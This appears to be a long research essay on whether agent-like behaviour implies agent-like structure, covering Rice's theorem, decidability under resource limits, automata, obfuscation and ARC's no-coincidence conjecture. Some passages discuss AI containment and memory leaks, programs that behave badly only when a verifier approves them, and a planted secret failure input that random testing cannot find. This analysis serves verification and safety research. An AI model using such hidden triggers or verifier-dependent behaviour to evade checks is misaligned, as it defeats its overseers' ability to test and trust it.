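Many natural properties remain undecidable, however. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) shows that no algorithm can determine whether a primitive recursive function ever gives the same output for two different inputs. "Solves every maze" is also undecidable for LOOP programs, because the program U can be written in LOOP. U runs M on w for n steps before it answers an n-by-n maze, and it solves every maze if and only if M never halts on w. A restricted language therefore doesn't let us recognise all the maze-solvers written in it, but we can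 design a language in which every program is a maze-solver.

### A language of maze-solvers

The original maze task allows only one right answer per maze, so all maze-solvers compute the same function, and a language that contains only the searcher is enough to express it. Now suppose that the program may print any list of moves, however long, that leads from the start to the exit without entering a wall. If no path exists, it must still print "none". Every solvable maze then has infinitely many right answers, because the list can include stepping back and forth.

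Take any program p and any whole number k, and put them into a fixed wrapper that does the following with a maze of n squares:

1. run p on the maze for at most nᵏ + k steps;
2. if p has finished and printed a list of moves, follow the moves on the grid, and print the list if it leads to the exit without entering a wall;
3. otherwise, run the searcher and print its answer.

An algorithm can recognise wrapped programs by comparing their text with the wrapper. Every wrapped program solves every maze, because it prints either a path it has checked or the searcher's answer. It also runs in polynomial time, since the clock limits p and both the check and the searcher are fast.

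Conversely, suppose a program p solves every maze in polynomial time. For a large enough k, p always finishes within nᵏ + k steps. If we wrap p with this k, the wrapped program prints p's path for every solvable maze. For an unsolvable maze, p prints "none", which isn't a path, so the searcher runs and also prints "none". The wrapped program therefore has the same behaviour as p. So the functions that wrapped programs compute are exactly the polynomial-time maze-solving functions.

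This argument doesn't require us to understand p or to be able to prove that p works. A formal system may be unable to prove that p solves every maze, but p still has a wrapped twin with the same behaviour, and a short proof about the wrapper shows that the twin is correct.

This is a positive answer to the third version of the question, but it isn't the theorem that Garrabrant wanted. Every wrapped program contains a searcher, and wrapped programs produce every efficient kind of maze-solving behaviour, but the searcher is there only because we chose it as the fallback. If p is good, the searcher runs only on mazes without a path, and p may find its paths in some quite different way. If we used the matrix program as the fallback instead, the new language would capture exactly the same functions, and its wrapper would contain no searcher. So finding a language that matches a class of behaviours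 needn't tell us anything about the architecture that those behaviours require.

### Why no language captures every maze-solver

The wrapper relies on a time limit. Without one, no checkable language can contain only maze-solvers and still include a program for every computable maze-solving function.

Suppose there were such a language. We could list its programs p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on by going through all texts in order and keeping the ones that pass the check. We can also list the solvable mazes m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on. Now consider a program D that prints "none" if a maze has no path. Otherwise, D finds the maze's position i in the list and runs pᵢ on it. This always finishes, because every program in the language solves every maze. D then computes the searcher's path and prints it if pᵢ printed a different one. If pᵢ printed the same path, D prints that path with two extra moves in front,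 one step along the path and one step back.

D solves every maze, but its answer to m₁ differs from p₁'s, its answer to m₂ differs from p₂'s, and so on. So no program in the language has the same behaviour as D, which contradicts the assumption.

This is a diagonal argument like Cantor's. It applies to any class of functions that we can list so that an algorithm can evaluate each function on each input. According to *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, one such class consists of the functions that we can prove, using Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers), give an output for every input.

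We could try to define a larger language by accepting any program that comes with a proof in Peano arithmetic that it solves every maze. The diagonal argument then produces a maze-solving function none of whose programs has such a proof. This is stronger than the earlier result that a formal system can't prove that some maze-solving programs work, since for each of those programs there might still have been another that computes the same function and does have a proof.

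The argument works only if each maze has at least two right answers. In the original task each maze has only one, so D would have no other answer to switch to. The difficulty therefore comes from having several ways to reach the goal combined with having no time limit.

### A structure that every implementation shares

For some simple machines, behaviour forces a certain internal structure. A *finite automaton* has a fixed, finite set of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. The current state and the next symbol determine the new state, and the state at the end determines the answer.

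Suppose a walker starts facing north, and the input is a list of quarter turns, L for left and R for right. The automaton outputs whether the walker ends up facing north. Two lists are equivalent if adding the same turns to both always gives the same output. LL and RR are equivalent, because both leave the walker facing south. L and R are not, because adding an L brings the walker back to north after R but not after L. There are four classes of equivalent lists, one for each compass direction.

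An automaton with one state per class can do the task. No smaller one can, because after two lists that lead to the same state, an automaton gives the same answers to whatever follows. Lists from different classes must therefore lead to different states. Every reachable state of every correct automaton thus belongs to exactly one compass direction, so we can work out the walker's heading from the state, regardless of who built the automaton or why.

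For example, an automaton could have eight states, numbered 0 to 7, start in state 0, and go up by one for each R and down by one for each L, with 7 and 0 next to each other. It answers "yes" in states 0 and 4. Its states map onto the smaller automaton's:

| States of the larger automaton | Heading | After R | After L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | north | 1 or 5 (east) | 7 or 3 (west) |
| 1 and 5 | east | 2 or 6 (south) | 0 or 4 (north) |
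| 2 and 6 | south | 3 or 7 (west) | 1 or 5 (east) |
| 3 and 7 | west | 4 or 0 (north) | 2 or 6 (south) |

The *Myhill–Nerode theorem* generalises this. A finite automaton can produce a behaviour if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent inputs. The smallest automaton then has one state per class and is unique apart from state names. Every automaton with the same behaviour maps onto it in the way shown above, after we remove any states that no input can reach.

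An algorithm can always find a finite automaton's unreachable states, the counterpart of code that never runs, by following the arrows from the start. It can then merge any states that behave the same on every further input, which in the example reduces the eight states to four. We can check whether another automaton has the same behaviour by reducing it too and comparing the results. So for finite automata, a checkable condition on the machine's description identifies exactly the machines with a given behaviour.

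The compass states even fit the definition of a world model, since we can predict from them how a turn will change the walker's heading. But the internal states that a behaviour requires depend on how the input arrives. Moyen and Simonsen consider automata that compare two binary numbers. If one number comes after the other, no finite automaton can determine whether they are equal, because it would have to remember the whole first number, which can be any length. If the digits of the two numbers alternate, a finite automaton can do it by remembering one digit at a time.

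The theorem also doesn't determine how a machine computes its next state. A program could look up the new heading in a table with eight entries or calculate it by adding or subtracting one, and both programs would correspond to the same smallest automaton. A machine that reads a small maze square by square must be in different states after two different beginnings if the same ending could require different answers. The search program meets this requirement by storing the grid, and a lookup table can meet it if it is arranged as a tree that branches at each square. So a machine with this behaviour must keep a record of the maze, but it doesn't have to search.

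### Which version does Garrabrant's question need?

Agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture only if every program with the behaviour has the architecture. A restricted language can't establish this, because it only guarantees that at least one suitable program exists for each behaviour. If an unfamiliar program solves mazes in polynomial time, we know that a wrapped program with the same behaviour exists, but we learn nothing from this about the unfamiliar program's structure.

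The implication could be true of every program even if no algorithm could recognise the programs to which it applies. Scanning arbitrary code for agents would require a test that always answers correctly, and Rice's theorem rules that out for any nontrivial semantic class. But Garrabrant hoped for a theorem rather than a test, and the fourth version, a structure that every implementation must share, comes closest. To make the two specifications equivalent, the structure would also have to guarantee the behaviour, as the smallest automaton does.

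Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a result of this kind. The main obstacle is that programs with very different structures can behave identically. The matrix program behaves exactly like the searcher, and the table does too for mazes up to five by five. Such a result would therefore have to specify a structure that all three share, which must be weaker than search, unless it excludes some of these programs on grounds other than their behaviour.

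## Does the theorem apply to machines with limited memory and time?

When Wentworth set out the agent structure problem in 2022, he anticipated a disproof that treats agents and environments as arbitrary programs and then cites Rice's theorem. Wentworth thought such a disproof would show little, because real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs. A proof that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure needs only one framework that plausibly fits the real world, whereas a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks. Some disproofs do carry over to other frameworks. Wentworth's example is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, whose proof works for any sufficiently expressive system of arithmetic.

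Real programs differ from the arbitrary programs covered by Rice's theorem partly because people or training processes selected them, and partly because they run on limited hardware and have limited time to act. How the hardware and time limits affect the argument behind the theorem depends on whether those limits grow with the size of the task.

### Limits that grow with the task

The usual proof of Rice's theorem relies on the program T, which may run forever. The program U, which simulates M on w for n steps before it answers an n-by-n maze, always halts, but it is still impossible to decide whether U solves every maze. In n steps M can use at most n new cells of memory, so U needs only slightly more time and memory than the searcher. "Solves every maze" is therefore undecidable even among programs that run in polynomial time and need little memory.

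Rice's theorem doesn't fully hold, because some nontrivial properties become decidable, as they do for LOOP programs. But a property stays undecidable if there are functions f and g such that f has the property, but following f up to any given size of maze and g beyond it gives a function that lacks the property. A program can then compute f up to the size at which it detects that M has halted, and g beyond that size, so it has the property if and only if M never halts. For "solves every maze", f is the searcher's function and g always gives "none". Goal-directed behaviour also meets this condition if it means bringing about an outcome in each of infinitely many situations.

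This conflicts with a lemma in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025), according to which an outside algorithm can decide every behavioural property of machines weaker than Turing machines, including machines whose memory is only as long as their input. Azadi argues that such a machine has finitely many possible configurations, so it must either halt or repeat one. This makes its behaviour decidable on any single input, but not across all inputs. For any Turing machine M and input w, a machine with this much memory can simulate M on w for as many steps as its own input has symbols, and answer "yes" if M halts in that time. It answers "yes" to at least one input if and only if M halts on w. Since no algorithm can decide in general whether M halts on w, none can decide whether such machines ever answer "yes".

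### Limits that stay fixed

Suppose we care only about mazes up to 17 squares by 17, and we count a program that takes more than a billion steps on a maze as giving no answer. We can then run any program on each of these mazes for at most a billion steps and compare its answers with the searcher's. This procedure always finishes and gives a correct verdict.

Under these limits, Rice's theorem no longer rules out a positive answer to even the strictest version of Garrabrant's question, which requires a condition on code that an algorithm can check and that picks out exactly the programs with the given behaviour. "Gives the right answer to each of these mazes within a billion steps" is such a condition, but it only restates the behaviour and implies nothing about how the program is organised.

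A fixed amount of memory is enough for decidability, even without a time limit. If a machine's entire state fits into s bits, it has at most 2ˢ possible states. If it is still running after 2ˢ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can reverse-engineer every neural circuit, under the paper's own definition of "reverse-engineer". But the proof requires nodes that can take infinitely many values, which makes the circuits as powerful as Turing machines. A network on a real computer stores each value in a limited number of bits, so the proof doesn't cover it.

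Checking every case would take an enormous amount of time. A 300-bit input has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a 17-by-17 maze takes slightly more than 300 bits to describe. At a billion billion inputs per second, checking all 2³⁰⁰ would take about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe.

The self-referential proof of Rice's theorem can be scaled down to show that even a cleverer test can't be arbitrarily fast. Suppose a test of code never takes more than a million steps on programs up to some generous length. A program can run the test on its own code and then solve mazes only if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong about that program. The program takes little longer than a million steps plus the searcher's time. A test that is right about all programs with a given time limit must therefore sometimes take roughly as long as the programs themselves. This rules out only very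 fast tests. As far as this argument shows, the fastest correct test could take anywhere from about a billion steps to 10⁹⁰ runs.

### Does reading the code beat running it?

Complexity theorists have studied this gap using Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits. A circuit always produces an output, so the halting problem doesn't arise. The counterpart for circuits is *Circuit-SAT*, the problem of determining whether a given circuit outputs 1 for at least one input.

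Checking a maze-solver of fixed size is a Circuit-SAT problem. We take a circuit that is supposed to solve 17-by-17 mazes and add gates that compare its answer with the searcher's and output 1 if they differ. The combined circuit outputs 1 for some maze if and only if the maze-solver ever fails. Conversely, we can turn any circuit C into a maze-solver that gives the searcher's answer unless C outputs 1 on the bits that describe the maze. An efficient way to check all maze-solvers would therefore solve Circuit-SAT efficiently. This would prove that P equals NP, meaning that any problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists expect that P does not equal NP.

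Somebody who can only run a circuit with n input bits may have to try nearly all 2ⁿ inputs to find one for which it outputs 1. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) examines how much access to the circuit itself adds. It starts from the *Black-Box Hypothesis*, originally a "scaled-down Rice's theorem". Under this hypothesis, if a randomised algorithm can determine a property of functions in polynomial time from a circuit, then a randomised algorithm can also do so just by running the circuit on inputs of its choice, given an upper bound on the circuit's size. Hoyrup and Rojas found that a bound of this kind is all that code adds when programs always halt. The hypothesis is a similar claim about efficient algorithms.

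Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010) and also found evidence against a version of it. An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it unintelligible without changing its behaviour. Ideally, the rewritten code would be no more useful than the ability to run the program. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs, assuming there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

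Suppose one program, the lock, outputs a secret string β when it receives another secret string α, and outputs 0 otherwise. A second program, the tester, takes a program's code, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has the lock's code, however scrambled, can give it to the tester and get a 1. Someone who can only run the two programs has no such code to give the tester, and without guessing α or β can't tell the lock from a program that always outputs 0.

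The full construction is a family of programs. Given any efficient program that behaves the same as a member of the family, an algorithm can efficiently recover that member's original code. But an efficient algorithm that can only run a randomly chosen member cannot guess even one particular bit of its code noticeably better than chance. So all efficient implementations of such a function have something in common, as in the fourth version of Garrabrant's question, but it is recoverable information and need not correspond to any common architecture.

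Impagliazzo and colleagues explain that this disproves a stronger form of the Black-Box Hypothesis, which also covers properties that algorithms must determine correctly only for functions from a special family. They left the original hypothesis open. Proving it would also prove that P differs from NP, because Circuit-SAT is hard for anyone who can only run the circuit.

Disproving it also looks difficult, because some kinds of counterexample would give a faster algorithm for Circuit-SAT. Suppose we can efficiently determine from a circuit whether its function has some property, and that a function f with a small circuit gains or loses the property if we change its output on any one input. To find out whether a circuit C ever outputs 1, we proceed as follows:

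1. use a known randomised method to convert C into a circuit that, with reasonable probability, outputs 1 for exactly one input if C ever does, and for none otherwise;
2. build a circuit that computes f, but flips the output wherever the converted circuit outputs 1;
3. test both this circuit and the circuit for f for the property.

If C never outputs 1, both circuits compute f and the results agree. If the conversion left exactly one input on which C outputs 1, the new function differs from f at that input and the results differ. If only some of f's inputs matter, shifting the changed input at random gives a chance of hitting one that does. Like T and U, the new circuit contains an unknown computation that determines whether a well-understood function changes. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that any counterexample would lead to a fairly efficient algorithm for Circuit-SAT. The converse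 is known, because an efficient algorithm for Circuit-SAT would make Circuit-SAT itself a counterexample.

Other researchers have looked for a more literal analogue of Rice's theorem, in which every nontrivial property is hard. According to *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan began this search with counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make a circuit output 1. They proved that every nontrivial counting property is at least as hard as any NP problem whose instances have at most one solution.

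Restricting the form of the code can greatly change the advantage of reading it over running it. A *read-once branching program* is a flowchart that never reads the same input bit twice on any route. We can find out whether it ever outputs 1 by looking for a route from the start to a box marked 1, which is the kind of problem the searcher solves. Every such route corresponds to a possible input, because a bit that is read only once can't be required to be both 0 and 1. As Impagliazzo and colleagues point out, reading the flowchart answers the question quickly, whereas running it may require trying exponentially many inputs. By contrast, if a formula uses only AND and OR and contains each of its n input bits once, an algorithm can reconstruct it from about n² runs, so having the formula helps little.

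### Robots that never stop

A robot has to react in time, but there is no fixed limit on how long it operates. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, model a robot as a machine that repeats a cycle of sensing, computing and acting, with a fixed limit on the number of instructions per cycle. The robot's behaviour is the set of infinite sequences of situations and actions that it can produce, and the robot has a property if all those sequences have it.

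Suppose a robot faces an endless series of mazes and must never walk into a wall. A robot that stands still forever meets this requirement. We can build another that stands still while it simulates machine M on input w, a few steps per cycle, and walks into a wall if M halts. This robot meets the requirement exactly when M never halts on w, even though it never exceeds its time limit. For properties that a motionless robot lacks, such as "keeps solving mazes forever", we use a robot that solves mazes during the simulation and stops moving for good if M halts.

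Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove in this way that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property that meets two conditions:

- if a sequence of behaviour violates the property, it still does so after an initial period of standing still;
- if standing still forever violates the property, it still does so after any initial period of activity.

The property "reaches an exit at least once" fails the second condition, because a robot can reach an exit and then stand still. But it is also undecidable, because a robot can be programmed to stand still until M halts and then walk to an exit.

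The simulation needs unlimited memory, so Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that the robot's processor is as powerful as a Turing machine or can pass the simulation to a computer elsewhere. The question becomes decidable if the robot has a fixed set of states and a finite automaton can also define the property. A limit on memory can therefore keep the theorem from applying, although a limit on reaction time doesn't.

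A robot with few internal states might use its surroundings as memory, for example by making marks on the floor. Azadi uses this idea to argue that any autonomous agent able to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation. Azadi counts simulating a universal Turing machine among those goals, and the argument needs an unlimited environment for the marks. In a finite building, the robot and the floor together have only finitely many states.

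Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a verifier that reads a robot's program, tests the robot for a limited time and then gives a verdict. Their counterexample is a robot that breaks the rule if the verifier approves it and obeys the rule if the verifier rejects it. The robot doesn't need a powerful processor, but it has to learn the verdict. The argument also depends on counting only what the robot does after the verdict it actually gets. A verifier could justifiably reject the robot for what it would have done after approval.

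### Containment and deadlines

Alfonseca and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to the containment of AI systems. Fox reports that they define a machine as contained if it never produces an output that harms humans. If we know exactly which outputs are harmful, containment is a nontrivial semantic property and therefore undecidable.

Fox doubts that containment depends on output alone. A program could write a dangerous secret into its memory, erase it and then print a harmless answer. Someone watching the memory could read the secret, even though the program produces the same output as one that never wrote it. If we count this as a leak, containment isn't a semantic property, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that whether containment is decidable is still an open question.

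However, we can apply the halting problem directly. Consider a program that runs a machine M on an input w and then prints the secret. If the simulation itself doesn't count as a leak, this program leaks the secret exactly when M halts on w. Fox is therefore right that Rice's theorem doesn't cover this definition of containment, but there is still no algorithm that can decide it for all programs.

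Fox calls any set of Turing machines a *trait*, and calls any trait that isn't semantic "syntactic". The word "syntactic" can mislead here, because an algorithm can't necessarily recognise such a trait from a machine's code.

The same applies to Fox's argument about time. In one example, an autonomous bus carrying schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff and two kinds of collision. Fox argues that a program that takes too long to decide in nearly every such case isn't moral, however good its eventual answers are. Fox calls a trait time-bounded if some computable function of the input's length limits the running time of every machine that has the trait. Such a trait can't be semantic, because any function a machine computes can also be computed by a program slow enough to exceed the limit.

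This puts time-bounded traits outside Rice's theorem, but many are still undecidable. One example is "solves every n-by-n maze within n¹⁰ steps", with a larger fixed allowance for mazes too small for the searcher to meet that limit. We can make U stop its simulation of M whenever continuing would exceed the limit. If M halts on w, U will still detect this on large enough mazes, so U has the trait if and only if M never halts on w. The bus is different because its deadline doesn't depend on the length of the input. Its computer can read only a limited amount of data and take a limited number of steps in one second, so we could in principle check every case.

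Fox also suggests a way to prove that intelligence is undecidable, using the theorem that a nontrivial semantic class remains undecidable if we add finitely many programs to it. The proof would require a function whose programs are all intelligent. But Fox conjectures that intelligence is time-bounded, and a time-bounded trait always excludes the slow programs for a function. If the conjecture is right, no such function exists, and the theorem can't apply.

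Fox acknowledges that non-semantic traits can be undecidable, but the proof has a gap. In it, Fox assumes that for each number n, some algorithm can recognise the machines that have n states and halt on every input, and infers that a single algorithm can do so for all n. That doesn't follow, because there could be a different algorithm for each n. Such algorithms do exist if the machines can use only a fixed set of symbols. There are then finitely many machines with n states, ignoring the names of the states, so an algorithm could contain a list of those that always halt. But no single algorithm can work out the correct list for every n.

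The result still holds because Fox's definition doesn't fix the number of symbols. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols, and a similar conversion proves that the trait is undecidable for all but the smallest values of n. The maze trait with the n¹⁰ limit is a simpler example of the same point.

### Agents with a budget

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies Rice's theorem to artificial general intelligence. Whether an agent counts as AGI depends on a set of tasks, how likely each task is, a measure of performance, and a budget for computation, memory, training samples, time and tool use. The agent must satisfy nine axioms, one of which requires it to reach a given score with at least a given probability on a randomly drawn task.

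Majumdar argues that being AGI is a nontrivial semantic property, so no algorithm can correctly determine for every agent whether it is AGI. In particular, an agent couldn't determine this for itself and all its possible successors. Majumdar concludes that plans for AI systems to improve themselves are ill-posed if they depend on such a determination.

The argument doesn't meet the premises of Rice's theorem, which concerns all programs. Majumdar considers only agents that stay within the budget, and programs like T don't. If we admitted all programs and counted those that exceed the budget as failures, the property would no longer be semantic, because a program within the budget behaves the same as some slower programs that exceed it.

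The conclusion can also be false. Suppose there are finitely many tasks, each with a fixed number of steps and finitely many possible observations and actions, and all the probabilities are rational numbers. For any agent, an algorithm can go through everything that might happen in each task, stop the agent if it exceeds the budget, and check whether it satisfies the axioms. This might take far too long in practice, but it always gives the right answer. Majumdar's assumptions don't exclude such cases, so the theorem doesn't hold as stated.

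Undecidability could return if there were infinitely many tasks and the budget grew with them. Even then, U might not be a counterexample, because it fails only on large mazes, and the axioms allow failure on a small share of tasks.

A weaker result holds if the certifier has less time than the agents. Suppose the certifier uses at most half of the time an agent has, and the other half is enough for the agent to satisfy the axioms. An agent can then run the certifier on its own code, fail every task if the certifier accepts it, and perform well if the certifier rejects it. So a certifier this fast can't be right about every agent. It could still be right about successors that an AI system designs to be easy to certify.

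## Does it help to accept a small probability of error?

A certifier that is wrong about a few odd agents might still be useful, and Garrabrant's first suggestion was to settle for high probability instead of certainty. The test could be allowed to misjudge a small share of programs, or a program could count as good enough despite failing on a small share of its inputs. Tolerating failures on a few inputs helps much more.

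### Wrong about a few programs

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) prove that, for one common kind of Turing machine, an algorithm can settle the halting problem for almost every program. Their paper, *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, first appeared in 2006. The machine's tape has a left end but no right end, and each square holds a 0 or a 1. For each combination of internal state and symbol, the program specifies a new state, a symbol to write, and a move to the left or right, so there are (4(n + 1))²ⁿ programs with n states and a separate halt state. The machine starts on the leftmost square. If it tries to move left from that square, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, which doesn't count as halting.

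The algorithm simulates a program for at most n steps. If the program halts or falls off the tape before repeating a state, the algorithm gives an answer. Otherwise it gives none. As n grows, the share of programs that get an answer approaches 100%.

This is because a randomly chosen program with very many states enters a new state at almost every early step. Among all the programs that have behaved identically so far, exactly half move left from the new state and half right. The machine therefore follows a random walk, with left and right equally likely at each step. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk reaches the left end and falls off with probability 1. If n is large enough, nearly all programs fall off before they repeat a state.

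The algorithm succeeds because almost all of these programs do nothing of interest. The share that ever halts approaches zero. A test for maze-solving that answers "no" to every program is likewise right about almost all of them, since almost all fall off the tape before answering any particular maze, but it is wrong about every program that does solve mazes.

The proof also depends on the tape having an end that the machine can fall off. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) left open the case of a tape that is infinite in both directions, and it was still open when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) wrote *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this sensitivity to the model unsatisfactory. They compare it to the choice of whether a text with a syntax error counts as a C++ program that does nothing, which programmers regard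 as a formality. If it does count, almost every C++ program does nothing, because far more texts have errors than not.

We can make halting easy to decide for most programs in any language by adding padding. If the programs are strings of bits, we can change the language so that a text runs only if its second half is all zeros, in which case the first half is the program. Every other text halts at once. The new language can still express every computable function, but "it halts" is now the right answer for almost every text. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set *almost decidable* if its undecidability can be confined to a negligible share of cases.

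Bienvenu and colleagues exclude such wasteful languages. They call a language *optimal* if, compared with any other language, its shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer. The language with the zeros isn't optimal, because it doubles the length of every program.

In an optimal language, every algorithm for the halting problem gives a wrong answer or no answer on at least a fixed positive share of the programs of up to n bits, for all large n. This share depends on the algorithm, and a well-chosen algorithm can have a tiny error rate for infinitely many n. But there is also a positive constant, the same for every algorithm, that the error rate reaches or exceeds for infinitely many n. These results also hold for algorithms that toss coins.

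The proof uses the number H of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knows H can run all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until H of them have halted. No others will ever halt, so they can then list every output and pick a string that isn't on the list. No program of up to n bits prints that string. But a program that contains H can print it, so H can't have a description much shorter than n bits.

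Suppose an algorithm were wrong about only one in 2ᵈ of these programs. The number of "yes" answers would be within about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of H, so the correction would take about n − d bits to write down. For large d, this would describe H in far fewer than n bits, which is impossible.

The result extends to mazes through the program T, which solves them only if M halts. Suppose that wrapping M in T always adds the same number of bits, c. The wrapped programs then make up about one in 2ᶜ of all programs. Because this share is fixed, if a test for maze-solving had an error rate that went to zero, its error rate on the wrapped programs would go to zero too, and it would solve the halting problem for almost all M.

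"Most programs" therefore has no fixed meaning until somebody chooses an encoding. Neither of these encodings resembles how people write programs, since nobody picks the bits at random. A claim that most programs with agent-like behaviour have agent-like structure needs a stated weighting of the programs, and any theorem about most high-performing policies needs one too.

### Failing on a few inputs

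Let D be a procedure for drawing mazes at random, and suppose we want a program to solve at least 99.9% of the mazes D produces. We draw 3,000 mazes independently and run the program on each. If its true failure rate is 0.1% or more, the probability that it passes all 3,000 is at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if it passes them all, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 0.1% of the mazes D produces. In general, if a program passes all m tests, we can conclude with the same confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/m.

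The 95% means that the procedure passes any given unreliable program at most one time in twenty. The share of passing programs that are reliable can be lower than 95%, because if nearly all the candidates are unreliable, most of those that pass may be too.

Sampling doesn't require access to the program's code, and the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of mazes. There are far too many 17-by-17 mazes to check a program on all of them, but running it on 3,000 of them for at most a billion steps each takes at most three trillion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in a few hours.

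The time limit is essential because, without it, someone waiting for T's first answer may wait forever. T's success rate is 100% if M halts and zero if M runs forever, but no randomised test can tell these two cases apart with high probability. If one could, an ordinary algorithm could run it on the possible sequences of coin tosses, take the majority verdict and so decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

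If we limit each run to a billion steps and count longer runs as failures, the test always finishes, but it also rejects programs that solve mazes slowly. The property it tests, "solves nearly all mazes from D within a billion steps", is not semantic, because it depends on speed.

This is how sampling avoids the theorem of Moyen and Simonsen, which covers only classes that contain every program for some function. The usual self-referential trick also fails. A program could run the sampling test on its own code in order to do the opposite of the verdict, but the test would run the program, which would start the test again, and so on. The program would run out of time before it reached a verdict, so it would fail, and the test would correctly reject it.

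### Why the test needs a gap

Sampling can't determine whether a success rate is exactly 99.9% or slightly less, and in general neither can any other algorithm. Suppose that D produces one particular small maze with a probability of exactly 0.1%, and that this maze has a path. We can write a program that prints "none" for this maze and treats all others as U does, so it stops solving them above some size if M halts. If M never halts, the success rate is exactly 99.9%. If M halts, the success rate is below 99.9% as long as D sometimes produces a solvable maze above that size, however rarely.

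An algorithm that could always determine whether the success rate reaches 99.9% would therefore decide the halting problem, even under a time limit that grows with the size of the maze.

Sampling also requires many more runs when the failure rate is close to the threshold. It takes about 2.7 billion runs to tell a failure rate of 0.0999% from one of 0.1001% with a 5% risk of error either way.

To fix this, we require the test to accept programs that fail on at most 0.01% of D and to reject those that fail on 0.1% or more, and we allow either verdict in between. The test with 3,000 runs and no failures allowed does this poorly, because a program with a failure rate of 0.01% passes only about 74% of the time. Drawing 10,000 mazes and allowing up to four failures works better. A program with a failure rate of 0.01% then passes over 99% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 0.1% passes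 about 3% of the time. More runs can make both kinds of error as rare as we like, but can't rule them out.

So a behavioural specification can be checked if it tolerates some failures, limits the time and leaves a gap between the failure rates it accepts and those it rejects. However, meeting it implies less about a program's structure than solving every maze does. If D produces mazes larger than five by five less than once in ten thousand draws, the lookup table passes the test too.

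### What rare inputs can hide

A program that fails on one input in a million has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 runs. Showing that its failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Suppose a maze-solver prints "none" only for one secret arrangement of walls on a 17-by-17 grid. No feasible number of random draws will find that arrangement, but whoever planted it can use it at will.

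*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives a similar example with a combination lock. Someone who hasn't tried any combinations can guess that the probability of opening the lock is zero. That guess is only slightly off, so it scores well on the usual measure of average error, even though it contains no information about the lock.

A sample also reflects only the distribution it came from, so testing on the training mazes of Langosco and colleagues could not have shown that the mouse was ignoring the cheese.

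To bound the probability of very rare failures, we have to use the program's code. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives a simple example. Suppose a program causes a catastrophe only if three conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the program's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each probability separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas observing all three conditions together would take about 10¹⁸.

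In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reports that methods that use a model's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling does. But the three-condition example works only because the program has a structure that someone can point out. The center's researchers believe that such structure exists whenever a program does something too unlikely to be chance, and they have tried to state this as a mathematical conjecture.

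### The no-coincidence conjecture

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, we would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. In 2025 Eric Neyman stated a version for circuits in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

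The circuits are *reversible*, meaning that each gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so we can work out a circuit's input from its output. Each circuit takes in and outputs 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

A random circuit would satisfy P only by an extremely unlikely coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If outputs behave as though they were random, each of these inputs has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so we expect about 2ⁿ exceptions to P. The probability of no exceptions is roughly e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, we expect 1,024 exceptions, and the probability of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

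Yet some circuits do have P, and for one of them the reason is obvious from the code. It flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros always produces an output ending in ones.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that reasons of this kind always exist and are short. More precisely, there is a verifier that runs in polynomial time and receives a circuit together with an *advice string*, which we can think of as a proposed explanation. The verifier meets two conditions:

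- for every circuit that has P, the verifier accepts some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, it accepts no advice string at all.

Neyman and colleagues first considered whether a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. This was too easy, because a verifier can run the circuit on a few random inputs and needs no advice. Sampling doesn't work for P, because a circuit may have only 2ⁿ exceptions among its 2²ⁿ inputs, which is too few for a sampler to find when n is large. The verifier therefore seems to need information about the circuit's internals.

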